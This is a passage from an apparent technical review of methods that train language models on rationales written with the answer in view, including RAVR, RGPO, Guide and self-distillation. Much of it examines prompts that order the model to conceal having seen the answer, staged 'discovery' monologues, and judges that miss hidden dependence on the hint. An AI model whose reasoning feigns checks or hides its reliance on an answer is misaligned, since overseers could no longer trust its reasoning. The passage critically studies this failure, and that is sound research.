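RAVR's prompt requires this concealment. The rationale must be a first-person monologue that reads as a "genuine, first-encounter, real-time discovery", and it may include mistakes and backtracking. It must not mention or imply that the writer has seen the answer. The prompt bans phrases such as "according to the answer", as well as "for the first time" and any other wording that would reveal the simulation.

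Read literally, such a rationale misrepresents how it was produced. The model had the answer before it started writing, so any doubt or change of mind it describes may have played no part in reaching that answer. STaR's hinted rationales also omit the hint, but most are short arguments that aren't presented as records of a search.

Lin and colleagues include the instruction because explanations of a known answer tend to be concise and direct, whereas in use the model has only the question and its reasoning is exploratory. Training on the concise explanations would teach the model a style unsuited to problems it still has to solve. When they removed the instruction, training often became unstable, which they attribute to the change in style.

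This is a reasonable defense, because a text can be worth imitating even if it misdescribes how it was produced. If the trained model later writes "let me check that" and does check it, the sentence is true. The risk is that the model learns to write such sentences without checking anything, because training on a rationale with a staged check rewards the model for writing that it has checked something, even if the check could never have changed the answer.

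The instruction also removes the clearest evidence a developer could use to find bad rationales. Lin and colleagues monitored leakage by searching for the phrase "reference answer", which became rarer in hinted rationales as training went on and never appeared in question-only ones. This search finds rationales that mention the hint, but not those that depend on it without mentioning it.

### Where RAVR raised accuracy

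Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B separately on CrossThink-QA and on DeepMath, a set of hard math problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and both are multiple-choice.

| Training data and method | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.46 | 53.48 | 37.08 |
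| CrossThink-QA, GRPO | 34.97 | 55.18 | 42.65 |
| CrossThink-QA, DAPO | 35.35 | 54.75 | 41.13 |
| CrossThink-QA, RAVR | 40.91 | 55.88 | 42.92 |
| DeepMath, GRPO | 33.21 | 54.55 | 43.04 |
| DeepMath, DAPO | 34.84 | 55.25 | 43.87 |
| DeepMath, RAVR | 34.60 | 55.50 | 45.00 |

RAVR beats DAPO by 5.56 points on GPQA-Diamond, though that is only 11 of the test's 198 questions. Elsewhere, it leads the better of GRPO and DAPO by about a point or less, and in one case it is slightly behind. On GPQA-Diamond, the untrained model scores below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of every method's gain there may come from learning to finish with a usable answer within the 8,192-token limit.

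RAVR's reasoning also used "wait" less often and "therefore" more often than GRPO's, which Lin and colleagues read as less dithering and firmer conclusions. They add that hinted rationales tend to stop once they reach the reference answer. This resembles the confident, linear style that Peng and colleagues warn about. On mathematics, however, RAVR also used "alternatively" more often, which suggests more exploration, and we can't tell from word counts which reading is right.

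Lin and colleagues' ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, suggest that hints contribute less in mathematics. Removing the KL penalty, which links the two kinds of reasoning, slightly improved results on the mathematics data. They suggest that in mathematics the answer does little more than flag errors and prevent overthinking. Removing the question-only training hurt performance, especially in mathematics, which they attribute to the mismatch between training and inference.

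### Correcting for the hint

Zhou and colleagues use a separate hinted model and train it differently from TRICE's guide. The ordinary model writes rationales from the question alone, and the hinted model is trained to imitate them, with more weight on those that lead to the correct answer more often. Its training examples are therefore approximate samples from the exact posterior. But if none of the ordinary model's rationales for a question leads to the correct answer, the hinted model gets no example for that question, so on the hardest questions it must rely on what it learned from easier ones.

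The ordinary model then trains on the hinted model's rationales. Each gets a weight with two factors: how often the ordinary model answers correctly after reading it, and

(p(r | x) / q(r | x, y))^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens. Without the exponent, this is the usual correction for the hint. Zhou and colleagues add the exponent because the full ratio varies wildly over thousands of tokens. It also removes the penalty on length that made TRICE's rationales shrink to nothing, but it weakens the correction enormously. TRICE's guide pasted in answers at a cost of about 42.5 nats, which would make the full ratio practically zero. Spread over a rationale of 1,000 tokens, the same cost reduces the weight by only 4%.

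Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, keep the answer itself out of the hint. In their method, Guide, GPT-4o reads the reference solution and writes three to five tips, under instructions not to give calculations that would bypass the student's reasoning. The model sees the tips only if all its unhinted attempts at a question fail. Each token of a hinted response then gets the weight

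w = p(token | question, earlier tokens) / q(token | question, hint, earlier tokens)

so a token that the hint made much more likely counts for less. When Nath and colleagues calculated the denominator as if the model had not seen the hint, training became unstable.

Guide's correction is still partial. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the response, as in the weight that STaR omits, but Guide weights each token only by its own ratio. Nath and colleagues also multiply each weight w by 1 / (P + w), where P is the 90th percentile of the weights in the response. This boosts tokens with low weights relative to the rest, which restores some of the hint's influence. They report modest gains from this step.

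Their theorem shows what the correction costs. To a first approximation, the extra benefit of hints on a question is proportional to

p (1 − p)^k

where p is the unhinted success rate and k is the number of attempts. With eight attempts and everything else equal, the benefit is greatest when the model succeeds about one time in nine, and it disappears as p approaches zero. Guide should therefore help most on questions that the model sometimes solves but happened to miss this time.

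Nath and colleagues ran their main experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. Guide, which gives hints only after the model fails, averaged 51.0% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for GRPO. When they gave hints on every question, the average fell to 41.0%, not far above the untrained model's 38.4%, so hints can evidently do harm when the model doesn't need them.

### Withholding the end of the solution

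Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, show the model the first 80% of a human-written solution, measured in sentences, and withhold the rest, which usually contains the final answer. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem by itself but allows it to follow the ideas in the hint. Before reinforcement learning begins, they fine-tune the model on correct solutions, both hinted and unhinted.

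The hints were tested on 4,428 olympiad-level problems, with 64 attempts per problem under each condition. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 68.58% of the problems without hints and 70.82% with them, a net gain of 2.24 points, or about 99 problems. It solved 5.85% of the problems only with a hint and 3.61% only without one. Two runs without hints would also differ somewhat by chance, so the 5.85% probably overstates how many problems the model solved because of the hints.

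Even when the last fifth of a solution is withheld, the visible part sometimes reveals the answer. One of the paper's examples asks for the smallest possible value of a whole number n. The visible part of the solution ends by showing that n² is at least 2 × 2018^(2/3), or about 319.4, so n must be at least 18, and 18 is the answer. The remaining step is to show that 18 can be achieved, but an outcome filter would not detect it if the model skipped this step. In the paper's other example, the visible part proves that a set has at least 2n + 1 elements and then n − 1 more, which add up to the answer, 3n.

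After reinforcement learning with DAPO, the model that started with this fine-tuning scored 0.5 to 2.9 points higher on three competition benchmarks than one that started without it. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions gave much worse results. As with TRICE and ReST-EM, the model learned more from text it had written itself.

Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization (RGPO), by Phan, Hegde and colleagues, adjusts the length of the hint for each problem. The model starts with no hint. If all its unhinted attempts at a problem fail, the hint grows by one segment of the solution in the next pass through the data, and if any succeeds, the hint shrinks by one segment. When there is a hint, the prompt also includes an earlier attempt and its score, and the model must write a standalone solution that mentions neither the hint nor the attempt. RGPO keeps a hinted solution only if it scores higher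 than every unhinted attempt, then trains the model to write it from the question alone.

A simulation tested how much the amount of help matters. In it, the model solves problems through a series of choices. Hard problems contain four choices, each of which the model initially gets right one time in 16, so it gets all four right about once in 65,000 attempts. Accuracy on new hard problems, without hints, was 0% for GRPO and 99.5% for RGPO. When the model always saw the full solution, including the answer, and trained on the responses with the hint still in the prompt, accuracy was 1%, no better than guessing.

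Another version is closer to STaR. The model always saw the full solution when generating responses, but it trained on those responses with the hint removed. It then solved 71.2% of the hard training problems and 1% of the new ones. It had memorized answers to the training problems, so accuracy on those problems alone would have looked like progress.

RGPO's own result in the simulation depends on unusually good grading. A simulated rationale earns a reward only if every step is valid, so it can't reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Real outcome filters don't rule this out, and Phan, Hegde and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not guarantee "genuine reasoning quality".

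One solution that RGPO accepted shows the problem. The question asks for the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square. The model's first attempt had the right answer, 36, but scored zero because the answer was not in the required format. The revision puts 36 in a box and correctly counts its nine factors. But it arrives at 36 through an irrelevant discussion of perfect numbers and never rules out 4, 9, 16 or 25. RGPO counts this as an improvement and trains the model to reproduce it.

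One variant of RGPO uses feedback on the model's failed attempt instead of a solution. In a puzzle where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, a program generated this feedback, for example that the result was 12 too low. The model reached 36.67% accuracy with feedback and 40% with worked solutions. The published scores are all multiples of 3.33, which suggests that the test had 30 puzzles and the two methods differed by one. Feedback may therefore provide much of the benefit of a worked solution without revealing the solution the reasoning must reach, at least on tasks where a program can diagnose the error.

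### Testing reliance on the reference

Phan, Hegde and colleagues also tested whether training had made models dependent on the reference solution. They used MM-Math, a set of mathematics problems with images, to compare RGPO with training that always provided the full solution. At test time, the models received a correct solution, no solution, or a solution with its contents shuffled and a note that they could use it if it was helpful.

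| Solution shown at test time | Trained with full solutions | Trained with RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| None | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| Shuffled | 20.4% | 25.5% |

The first two rows support their case. The model trained with full solutions did slightly better when it had one to follow and worse without one. They also take the last row as evidence that RGPO makes a model more resistant to corrupted guidance. But the shuffled solution lowered accuracy by 13.2 points for one model and 12.9 for the other, so both still failed on problems they could otherwise have solved. RGPO's lead in that row is almost entirely the lead it already had without a hint.

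## Reverse chain-of-thought generation and instructions to hide the answer

Developers who show a model the answer often tell it not to reveal that it has seen the answer, and RAVR's prompt includes lengthy instructions of this kind. Peng and colleagues measured how such instructions affect the text in reverse chain-of-thought generation, in which a model receives a question and a finished answer and writes reasoning that leads from the question to the answer.

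STaR's answers were mostly options and numbers, but here each answer is a full chat reply. The questions are queries that people typed into LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots. Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, drafted several replies to each query, scored them, merged the best parts and repeated the process. The final replies have no reasoning attached. An outcome filter helps little here, because a query can have many acceptable replies and the model writing the reasoning has already been given one of them.

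### Three measures of anchoring

Peng and colleagues call the visible answer's influence on the rationale "anchoring". In an invented example, a user asks where to spend four days in March, and the reply recommends Lisbon. Here x is the question, r is the rationale and y is the whole reply.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the reply's wording that reappears in the rationale:

A_lex = LCS(r, y) / |y|

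LCS is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |y| is the length of the reply. The final version of the paper also filters out overlap with the question, since a rationale can take "March" from the question rather than the reply. A model can lower this score just by paraphrasing the reply.

Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in uncertainty about the rationale's next token when the reply is visible:

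A_traj = (1/|r|) Σ_t [ H(p(· | x, r_<t)) − H(p(· | x, y, r_<t)) ]

H is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and r_<t is the rationale up to token t. Suppose the rationale so far ends with "the best choice is". A model given only the question might assign equal probability to eight cities, for an entropy of 3 bits. If it is also given the reply, it assigns nearly all the probability to "Lisbon", so the entropy is close to zero and the gap is about 3 bits. The gap is zero wherever the reply makes no difference to these probabilities. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured the gap at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through each rationale.

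This measure comes closest to capturing the mismatch between training and inference, because a student will have to write the same tokens without seeing the reply. They argue that the gap can't be negative on average, since extra information reduces entropy. That holds within a single consistent distribution, but a model's outputs under two different prompts need not belong to the same one. The measured averages were all positive.

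Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction. It is the fraction of the reply's unpredictability that disappears once a model has read the rationale:

A_prob = [ ℓ(y | x, r) − ℓ(y | x) ] / [ −ℓ(y | x) ]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the reply's tokens, in bits, and scores are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If ℓ is −2 bits given the question alone and −1.9 bits after the rationale, the score is 0.05.

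### What the order to hide the answer changed

The neutral prompt asks for a solution and then an explanation of the reasoning that leads to it. The suppression prompt also tells the model not to state or hint at the solution in the explanation, and repeats this instruction three times. A stronger version forbids any sign of having "peeked" and threatens punishment by an "Almighty Ruler". The table gives scores for rationales in the main experiment, which used Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small open reasoning model. The skeleton row shows the method Peng and colleagues propose, in which the model writes a plan before the rationale.

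| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

These scores are on relative scales and are not percentages. For trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, zero is the average for rationales that the model wrote without seeing the reply, and 50 is the median of the four prompts. The lexical scale is similar, but it caps each rationale's score before averaging, which can hide part of a change. Judging from the underlying figures, lexical overlap was about 15% with the neutral prompt and about 13% with the two suppression prompts.

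The instruction to hide the answer removed some of the reply's wording from the rationale but made the rationale more dependent on the reply, according to the trajectory measure. The raw score rose by about a tenth, from 31.5 to 34.7. Rationales written without the reply scored 2.3, so the instruction did not bring the text any closer to what the model would write unaided.

The evidence for this rise is weaker than it looks in the table. When Peng and colleagues repeated the measurement with Qwen3-8B, suppression raised trajectory anchoring only from 49.6 to 50.8. They also seem to have reused the same rationales and changed only the model that scored them, because the lexical scores match those from the first test. If so, the second test checks the measure but doesn't show that another model would respond to the instruction in the same way.

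The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used "entropic anchoring" instead of trajectory anchoring to describe how a model's uncertainty rises and falls over a rationale. In that version, suppression raised the entropic score from 55.9 to 57.4 and probabilistic anchoring from 37.0 to 43.6. Peng and colleagues later found that the entropic score depended heavily on the length of the rationale. After they corrected for an answer-blind baseline, suppression and the neutral prompt scored almost the same, and they wrote that the claimed increase was "no longer robust". Probabilistic anchoring now falls slightly under suppression.

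They had good reason to replace the old measure, and they openly explain why. But neither of the increases they first reported held up, so the claim now depends on a measure they introduced afterwards. The abstract on the conference website still describes the entropic measure.

### The white bear explanation

Peng and colleagues explain their result with ironic process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner set out in 1994. According to the theory, people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. A model told not to reveal the answer might similarly have to keep the answer active to check each token against it.

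The first version of the paper presented this partly as a formal proposition. The final version presents it as a hypothesis and lists ways to test it. If the hypothesis is right, suppression should make the model pay more attention to the reply while it writes than the neutral prompt does, and features of the reply should be easier to read from the model's internal activity. Copying answer-related activity from one run into another should also have a larger effect under suppression. Peng and colleagues leave all these tests to future work.

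Another possible explanation for the rise in trajectory anchoring is that the rationale reveals less along the way, even if the writer depends on the reply exactly as much as before. Suppose a neutral rationale names Lisbon in its first line. A model that sees only the question and the rationale so far can then predict where the text is heading, so showing it the reply adds little. If the rationale must avoid naming Lisbon, the model can't reliably predict this until the end, and the gap between seeing the reply and not seeing it stays wide. The published scores can't distinguish this explanation from the ironic process.

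Research on forbidden concepts partially supports the theory. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found a rebound immediately after an instruction not to mention something, and a stronger one when long or related text followed the instruction. They also identified a few attention heads in the middle layers that amplify the forbidden tokens.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing neutral and suppression prompts, because it compares a forbidden concept with one that the prompt simply mentions. The forbidden concept was much easier to recover from the model's internal activity than one that never appeared, but harder to recover than one mentioned without a prohibition. The strong form of the theory predicts that the forbidden concept should be easier to recover than the mentioned one, but this happened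 only occasionally, in individual attention heads and middle layers. A model therefore clearly still represents a concept it has been told to hide, but there is only weak evidence that the prohibition makes the concept more active than simply mentioning it does.

### Planning before writing

The alternative that Peng and colleagues propose gives the model something else to aim at. It first writes a skeleton S, a numbered plan for the rationale. Each step has one of eight tags (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarize, backtrack, reflect or branch) and a short description of an operation without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes a paragraph for each step:

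S ~ p(S | x, y), then r ~ p(r | x, y, S)

The model can see the reply y in both stages, since both condition on it. The skeleton prompt got the lowest scores on all three measures, but they are still far from the scores of answer-blind rationales, which the model writes without seeing the reply. On the raw scales, the method closes about 40% of the gap between neutral and answer-blind rationales for lexical anchoring, 30% for trajectory anchoring and 22% for probabilistic anchoring.

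Peng and colleagues also ran the kind of test that RAVR lacks. They kept the question, replaced the visible reply with another, and had the model write the rationale again. The change in wording scored 0.812 with the neutral prompt and 0.799 with the skeleton prompt, where higher numbers mean more change. For content words, the scores were 0.903 and 0.856. The rationales therefore changed almost as much with a skeleton as without one. But the test has no baseline for how much two rationales written from the same reply differ, so some of that change may be ordinary variation.

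A stricter test would hide the reply in the second stage and have the model write from the question and the skeleton alone. They describe this experiment but say they did not run it. It would show how much of the improvement comes from the skeleton, and it might also be a better method, since the skeleton would be the model's only source of information about the reply.

They do prove a limit on how much the plan can contain. For a skeleton with n steps,

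I(y; S | x) ≤ n log₂ 8 + Σ ε_i

where I is the information that the skeleton carries about the reply, in bits, and ε_i is the most that the description in step i can reveal. Each tag carries at most 3 bits, so ten tags carry at most 30. That is tiny compared with a long chat reply. But the answer to a problem in AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only about 10 bits. For such problems, the limit would allow the tags alone to encode the answer. It also doesn't apply to the second stage, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

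In the first tenth of the text, the skeleton rationales revealed about twice as much of the reply as the neutral ones, and they revealed less only in the later parts. This may matter because, in Lee and colleagues' study of mathematics, early statements of the answer caused most of the harm. A hint about the general direction of a chat reply may be much less harmful than a stated number, but we can't assume that the skeleton method's benefits in one setting carry over to the other.

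The skeleton prompt also includes instructions to build towards the conclusion gradually and to avoid restating the reply's wording, which amount to mild suppression. The comparison therefore doesn't purely test planning against suppression. Separating the two would require a prompt with the same writing advice but no skeleton.

### When a predictable answer is no fault

A valid derivation makes its answer predictable. If a rationale for x³ + x = 222 factors both sides and shows that x must be 6, a reader can predict "6" with near certainty, so the rationale scores close to the maximum on probabilistic anchoring. RAVR rewards hinted rationales for raising the probability of the answer, which is much the same quantity that Peng and colleagues want to reduce. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the answer also favors rationales that make the answer more probable.

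Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning should help to predict the answer, but they object to a "disproportionately high" score, which they take as a sign that the rationale contains the answer in compressed form. They don't give a threshold. To check that lower scores didn't come from rationales losing track of the task, they had a judge model decide whether each rationale was leading to the same kind of answer, with the same request, stance and type of product. The judge approved 98.9% of skeleton rationales and 99.6% of neutral ones.

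This answers the objection that the skeleton rationales drift off topic, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is as good. Under its instructions, the judge must not require any specific content from the reply and need not check whether the steps are sound, so a vague plan for the right kind of reply could pass.

Their position is more convincing for chat than for mathematics. Good reasoning about a trip in March could lead to Seville as easily as to Lisbon, so a rationale that makes one particular reply much easier to predict probably draws on that reply. Answer-blind rationales removed only 0.3% of the reply's unpredictability, compared with 5.8% for neutral ones. But because more than one reply can be reasonable, this baseline looks better than it is, since an answer-blind rationale may score low because it leads to a different reply. On a mathematics problem, a correct answer-blind solution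 would score about as high as a rationalization.

Trajectory anchoring is a better candidate for mathematics. Many steps in a sound derivation follow from earlier ones, so seeing the answer should make them only a little easier to predict. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Peng and colleagues made the rationales follow their skeletons more closely, trajectory anchoring fell from 33.3 to 27.8 while probabilistic anchoring rose from 40.8 to 44.1. They kept the looser version as their main method.

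### What the students learned

Peng and colleagues then had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, write rationales for 100,000 LMArena queries, and trained several smaller models on the rationales. In a second version of the skeleton method, they first fine-tuned the model that writes the rationales on examples of good skeletons and rationales. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard tests models on difficult user queries, and MultiChallenge tests them on long conversations.

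| Training rationales | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Suppression | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Stronger suppression | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The skeleton versions did best on every test. Fine-tuning the writer improved results further, though some of that gain may come from the stronger reasoning of Qwen3-Max, which wrote the rationales used to create the fine-tuning examples.

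The suppression results fit the anchoring scores less well. Trajectory anchoring implies that suppressed rationales should make worse training data than neutral ones. Qwen3-8B trained on suppressed rationales did clearly worse than the neutral version only on MultiChallenge, and did slightly better on ArenaHard, GPQA-Diamond and two further tests of emotional intelligence and instruction-following. Results for the larger Qwen3-32B give the theory more support, since its AIME score was 56.7% after training on neutral rationales and 49.2% after training on rationales written under the stronger suppression prompt.

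A cruder measure has predicted harm better. Lee and colleagues measured how much more often a model states the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning when it can see the answer. Across eight models, this difference correlated at 0.96 with the accuracy lost by training on hinted rationales. For one model from a family they had not used before, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points before training it and observed 17.6. Their measure requires a short answer that a program can search for, so it would not work on most chat replies.

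Instructing the model to hold the answer back worked better in Lee and colleagues' study. Deriving the answer first and stating it afterwards avoided most of the loss that came from arguing towards it. This suggests that the effect of a hiding instruction depends on the prompt it replaces. With the "neutral" prompt in Peng and colleagues' study, the model has to write an explanation leading to a solution it has already been given, so the prompt resembles the harmful instruction to argue towards the answer.

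### What the fall on AIME can show

Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 before this training. Training on neutral rationales reduced the score to 33.3%, and the best skeleton version in the table reached 44.2%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 21, 10 and about 13 correct answers.

Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to the training data, whose questions were chat queries with little competition mathematics. The experiment doesn't show that post-hoc rationalization caused it. To find out how much the visible reply contributed, they would have to train another copy of the model on the same queries with answer-blind rationales and test it on AIME. Neither the paper nor its appendices report such a result.

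The short length of the rationales could also explain much of the fall in performance. The skeleton rationales in the anchoring experiment averaged about 360 tokens, and the neutral ones were only slightly longer. If the training rationales were similar, four passes through 100,000 examples taught the model to reason in a few paragraphs. Reasoning models usually need thousands of tokens for hard competition problems, so training on short rationales could damage performance even if they were written without seeing the answer.

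In the paper's experiment on a subset of 16,000 training examples, students scored 46.7 on ArenaHard after training on the best of three answer-blind attempts and 44.0 after training on neutral reverse rationales. This suggests that answer-blind reasoning makes better training data for chat as well. But picking the best of three attempts can itself improve the data, so the 2.7-point difference does not isolate the harm from seeing the reply.

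For mathematics, Lee and colleagues ran the missing control. Hinted training lowered their student's score by about 27 points on olympiad-level problems, which were the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. The gap was between 26 and 29 points in each of three training runs. To check whether length was responsible, they cut each answer-blind rationale to the length of its hinted counterpart. The student trained on the shortened rationales scored 95.0% on MATH-500, almost the same as with the full ones.

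So hinted rationales can cause a loss on AIME almost as large as the one Peng and colleagues observed, but they may not have caused it in the chat experiment. Lee and colleagues' hinted rationales were typically about 18,000 characters long, roughly ten times as long as those for chat queries, so their length check doesn't cover texts that short. Their GPQA-Diamond results also suggest that something else caused at least part of the damage. Hinted training did no worse on that benchmark than answer-blind training (40.2% against 37.6%), whereas in Peng and colleagues' experiment the score fell from 58.1% to 49.5% after neutral training.

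Accuracy in mathematics falls less when a developer uses hints only for the problems that a model has failed, as STaR does. Lee and colleagues built a training set this way, and 45.8% of its rationales were hinted. The student trained on it scored 91.2% on MATH-500, compared with 95.2% when they left the hinted rationales out. With another model and a smaller share of hinted rationales, the loss was 1.5 points. Accuracy fell even though the hinted rationales covered problems that were otherwise missing from the training set.

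### A judge for independent-sounding text

A model that isn't told to hide the answer may reveal in its rationale that it was given one. One neutral rationale in Peng and colleagues' study, for a query about fans' interest in footballers' private lives, includes the step "Identify Key Themes from the Provided Response". Khanna and colleagues had the same problem when training a classifier for security alerts: hinted rationales cited the provided answer as a reason for the verdict. A student model can't use that reason because it won't be given the answer when it classifies real alerts.

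To fix this, they told the model to hide the answer and used a judge to keep only text that read as independent analysis. For each alert that the classifier got wrong, the untrained model wrote three rationales with the help of a hint, the judge scored them, and the program added the verdict afterwards.

The judge is told to give the lowest score to a rationale that mentions the given answer, cites no specific details of the alert, or opens with a phrase like "We need to" or "Let me". A rationale needs several details with their values to reach the pass mark of 3 out of 5, and a systematic analysis for full marks. The demand for details is useful, but the rule about openings only concerns style. A model that had never seen the answer might well begin with "Let me", and RAVR prompts its model for this kind of exploratory monologue. Selecting against this style may also remove expressions of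 doubt that a model could use.

One alert in the paper shows how even a rationale for the wrong verdict could pass the judge. The alert is labeled "process injection", a technique that malware uses to hide inside other programs. It concerns PowerPoint, which a standard Windows service had started. The security software had killed the parent process. The trained classifier correctly calls the alert benign, citing the program's normal launch and how common it is. A hinted model told "malicious" could instead cite the injection label and the killed process. Both rationales would refer to specific fields, so the judge could accept either.

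The filter therefore can't separate rationales that didn't depend on the hint from those whose dependence is well hidden. Filtering may still improve the data, but Khanna and colleagues' results suggest that the self-training stage, including the hinted rationales, mattered little for final accuracy. After reinforcement learning on the model's own unhinted attempts, accuracy was 81.7% without that stage and 82.6% with it. The stage did raise the share of malicious alerts that the system identified with high confidence, from 44.8% to 53.0%.

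Comparing the steps with known good reasoning, where it exists, would be a stronger check. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* does this for questions that require several facts, using two datasets with reference reasoning, HotpotQA/R4C and MuSiQue. Answer-conditioned rationales often failed to match the reference, even on questions that the model could answer without help. They left out key facts, followed flawed reasoning paths or added irrelevant steps, all faults that a judge of style could miss in a fluent rationale. Giving the model supporting evidence along with the answer helped substantially on HotpotQA/R4C, but less consistently on MuSiQue.

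Security alerts come without reference reasoning, but a developer could still test the judge by asking the model to defend the wrong verdict on alerts with known labels. If the judge passes rationales for the wrong verdict about as often as rationales for the right one, its score reflects how well the model presents a case rather than whether the evidence supports the verdict.

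## Self-distillation from a copy of the model that sees the solution

STaR's rationalization step trains a model on text that it wrote with the answer in its prompt. In on-policy self-distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes its reasoning from the question alone, and a copy of the same model with the solution in its prompt supplies a target for each token. This removes one source of train-inference mismatch, because the student trains only on text it could write at inference, but another remains because the targets still depend on the solution.

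### How the copy grades each token

Each training step has three parts:

1. The student writes a response r to the question x.
2. The copy reads the question, the solution c and the student's response. At every position, it calculates a probability for each possible next token. It writes nothing itself.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's.

The loss is

L = Σ_t D( p(· | x, c, r_<t) ‖ p(· | x, r_<t) )

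where r_<t is the response up to token t, and D is a divergence such as KL. Only the student's probabilities change in response to the loss. For a token the student actually wrote, the training signal is close to

A_t = log [ p(r_t | x, c, r_<t) / p(r_t | x, r_<t) ]

which is positive if seeing the solution makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

If the copy followed Bayes' rule, A_t would be an ideal grade, equal to the logarithm of the factor by which the token multiplies the student's chance of reaching the correct answer. Suppose the student has made a mistake and writes "wait". If that raises its chance of success from 20% to 40%, the grade is log 2, or about 0.7. But a hinted model need not follow Bayes' rule, and may instead assign high probability to text that reads like the solution. If the student gives "wait" a probability of 30% and the copy gives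 it 2%, the grade is about −2.7, even if the student needed to stop and check.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call the copy's role rationalization. As in *RAVR*, the premise is that explaining an answer is easier than finding one. The copy's prompt includes the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, but the copy never writes a solution, so there is no rationale to check.

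They also contrast their method with STaR, in which every token of a correct response gets the same credit and a question with no correct response gives no signal. Self-distillation grades every token, whether or not the final answer is right. They leave STaR's rationalization step out of the comparison, although it can also give a signal on failed questions.

### The first reported gains

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO, a version that needs no reference solution. The copy's prompt contains a successful attempt by the student at the same question, if there is one, or feedback such as an error message. In one example, the student writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The copy gives a lower probability than the student does to the few tokens that extend the list to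 n, and mostly similar probabilities to the rest.

SDPO averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, it scored 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on successful solutions that the copy had written, which is closer to what STaR does. That model scored 42.7%, so the informed copy was more useful for grading than for writing solutions to train on.

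SDPO's responses were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. Hübotter and colleagues regard much of the difference as filler, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". In their example, a multiple-choice question about how a molecule divides between octanol and water, the GRPO model writes "Wait" 25 times, remarks that it is going in circles, and picks the wrong option after 5,549 tokens. The SDPO model picks the right option, 2.61, after 764 tokens. But the part of its response that they print contains no calculation, only the argument that the value for such a molecule typically falls between 2.0 and 3.0 and that 2.61 is the only option in that range. Someone might give the same argument to justify an option chosen in advance.

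Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics using full reference solutions. The table shows average accuracy on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 competitions.

| Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning on solutions | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
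| 8 billion | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The last column uses the best checkpoint for each test separately, which overstates the method's performance. At step 100, the gain was large for the smallest model but only 0.2 points for the middle one. Zhao and colleagues warn that accuracy can collapse if training continues past that point. But self-distillation needs much less compute than GRPO because it generates one short response per question instead of eight long ones.

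### Uncertainty disappears from the text

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that SDPO shortened responses in mathematics too, but accuracy fell. They suspected that showing the solution to the copy of the model was removing what they call epistemic verbalization, the doubts and second thoughts a model expresses as it reasons.

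They first measured how a visible solution changes what a model writes. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a "thinking" model, which writes a long passage of exploratory reasoning before a short final solution. For 100 problems that it solved between 12.5% and 50% of the time, they put different amounts of help in the prompt and counted how often it used ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column is the count divided by the average length.

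| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its thinking part | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

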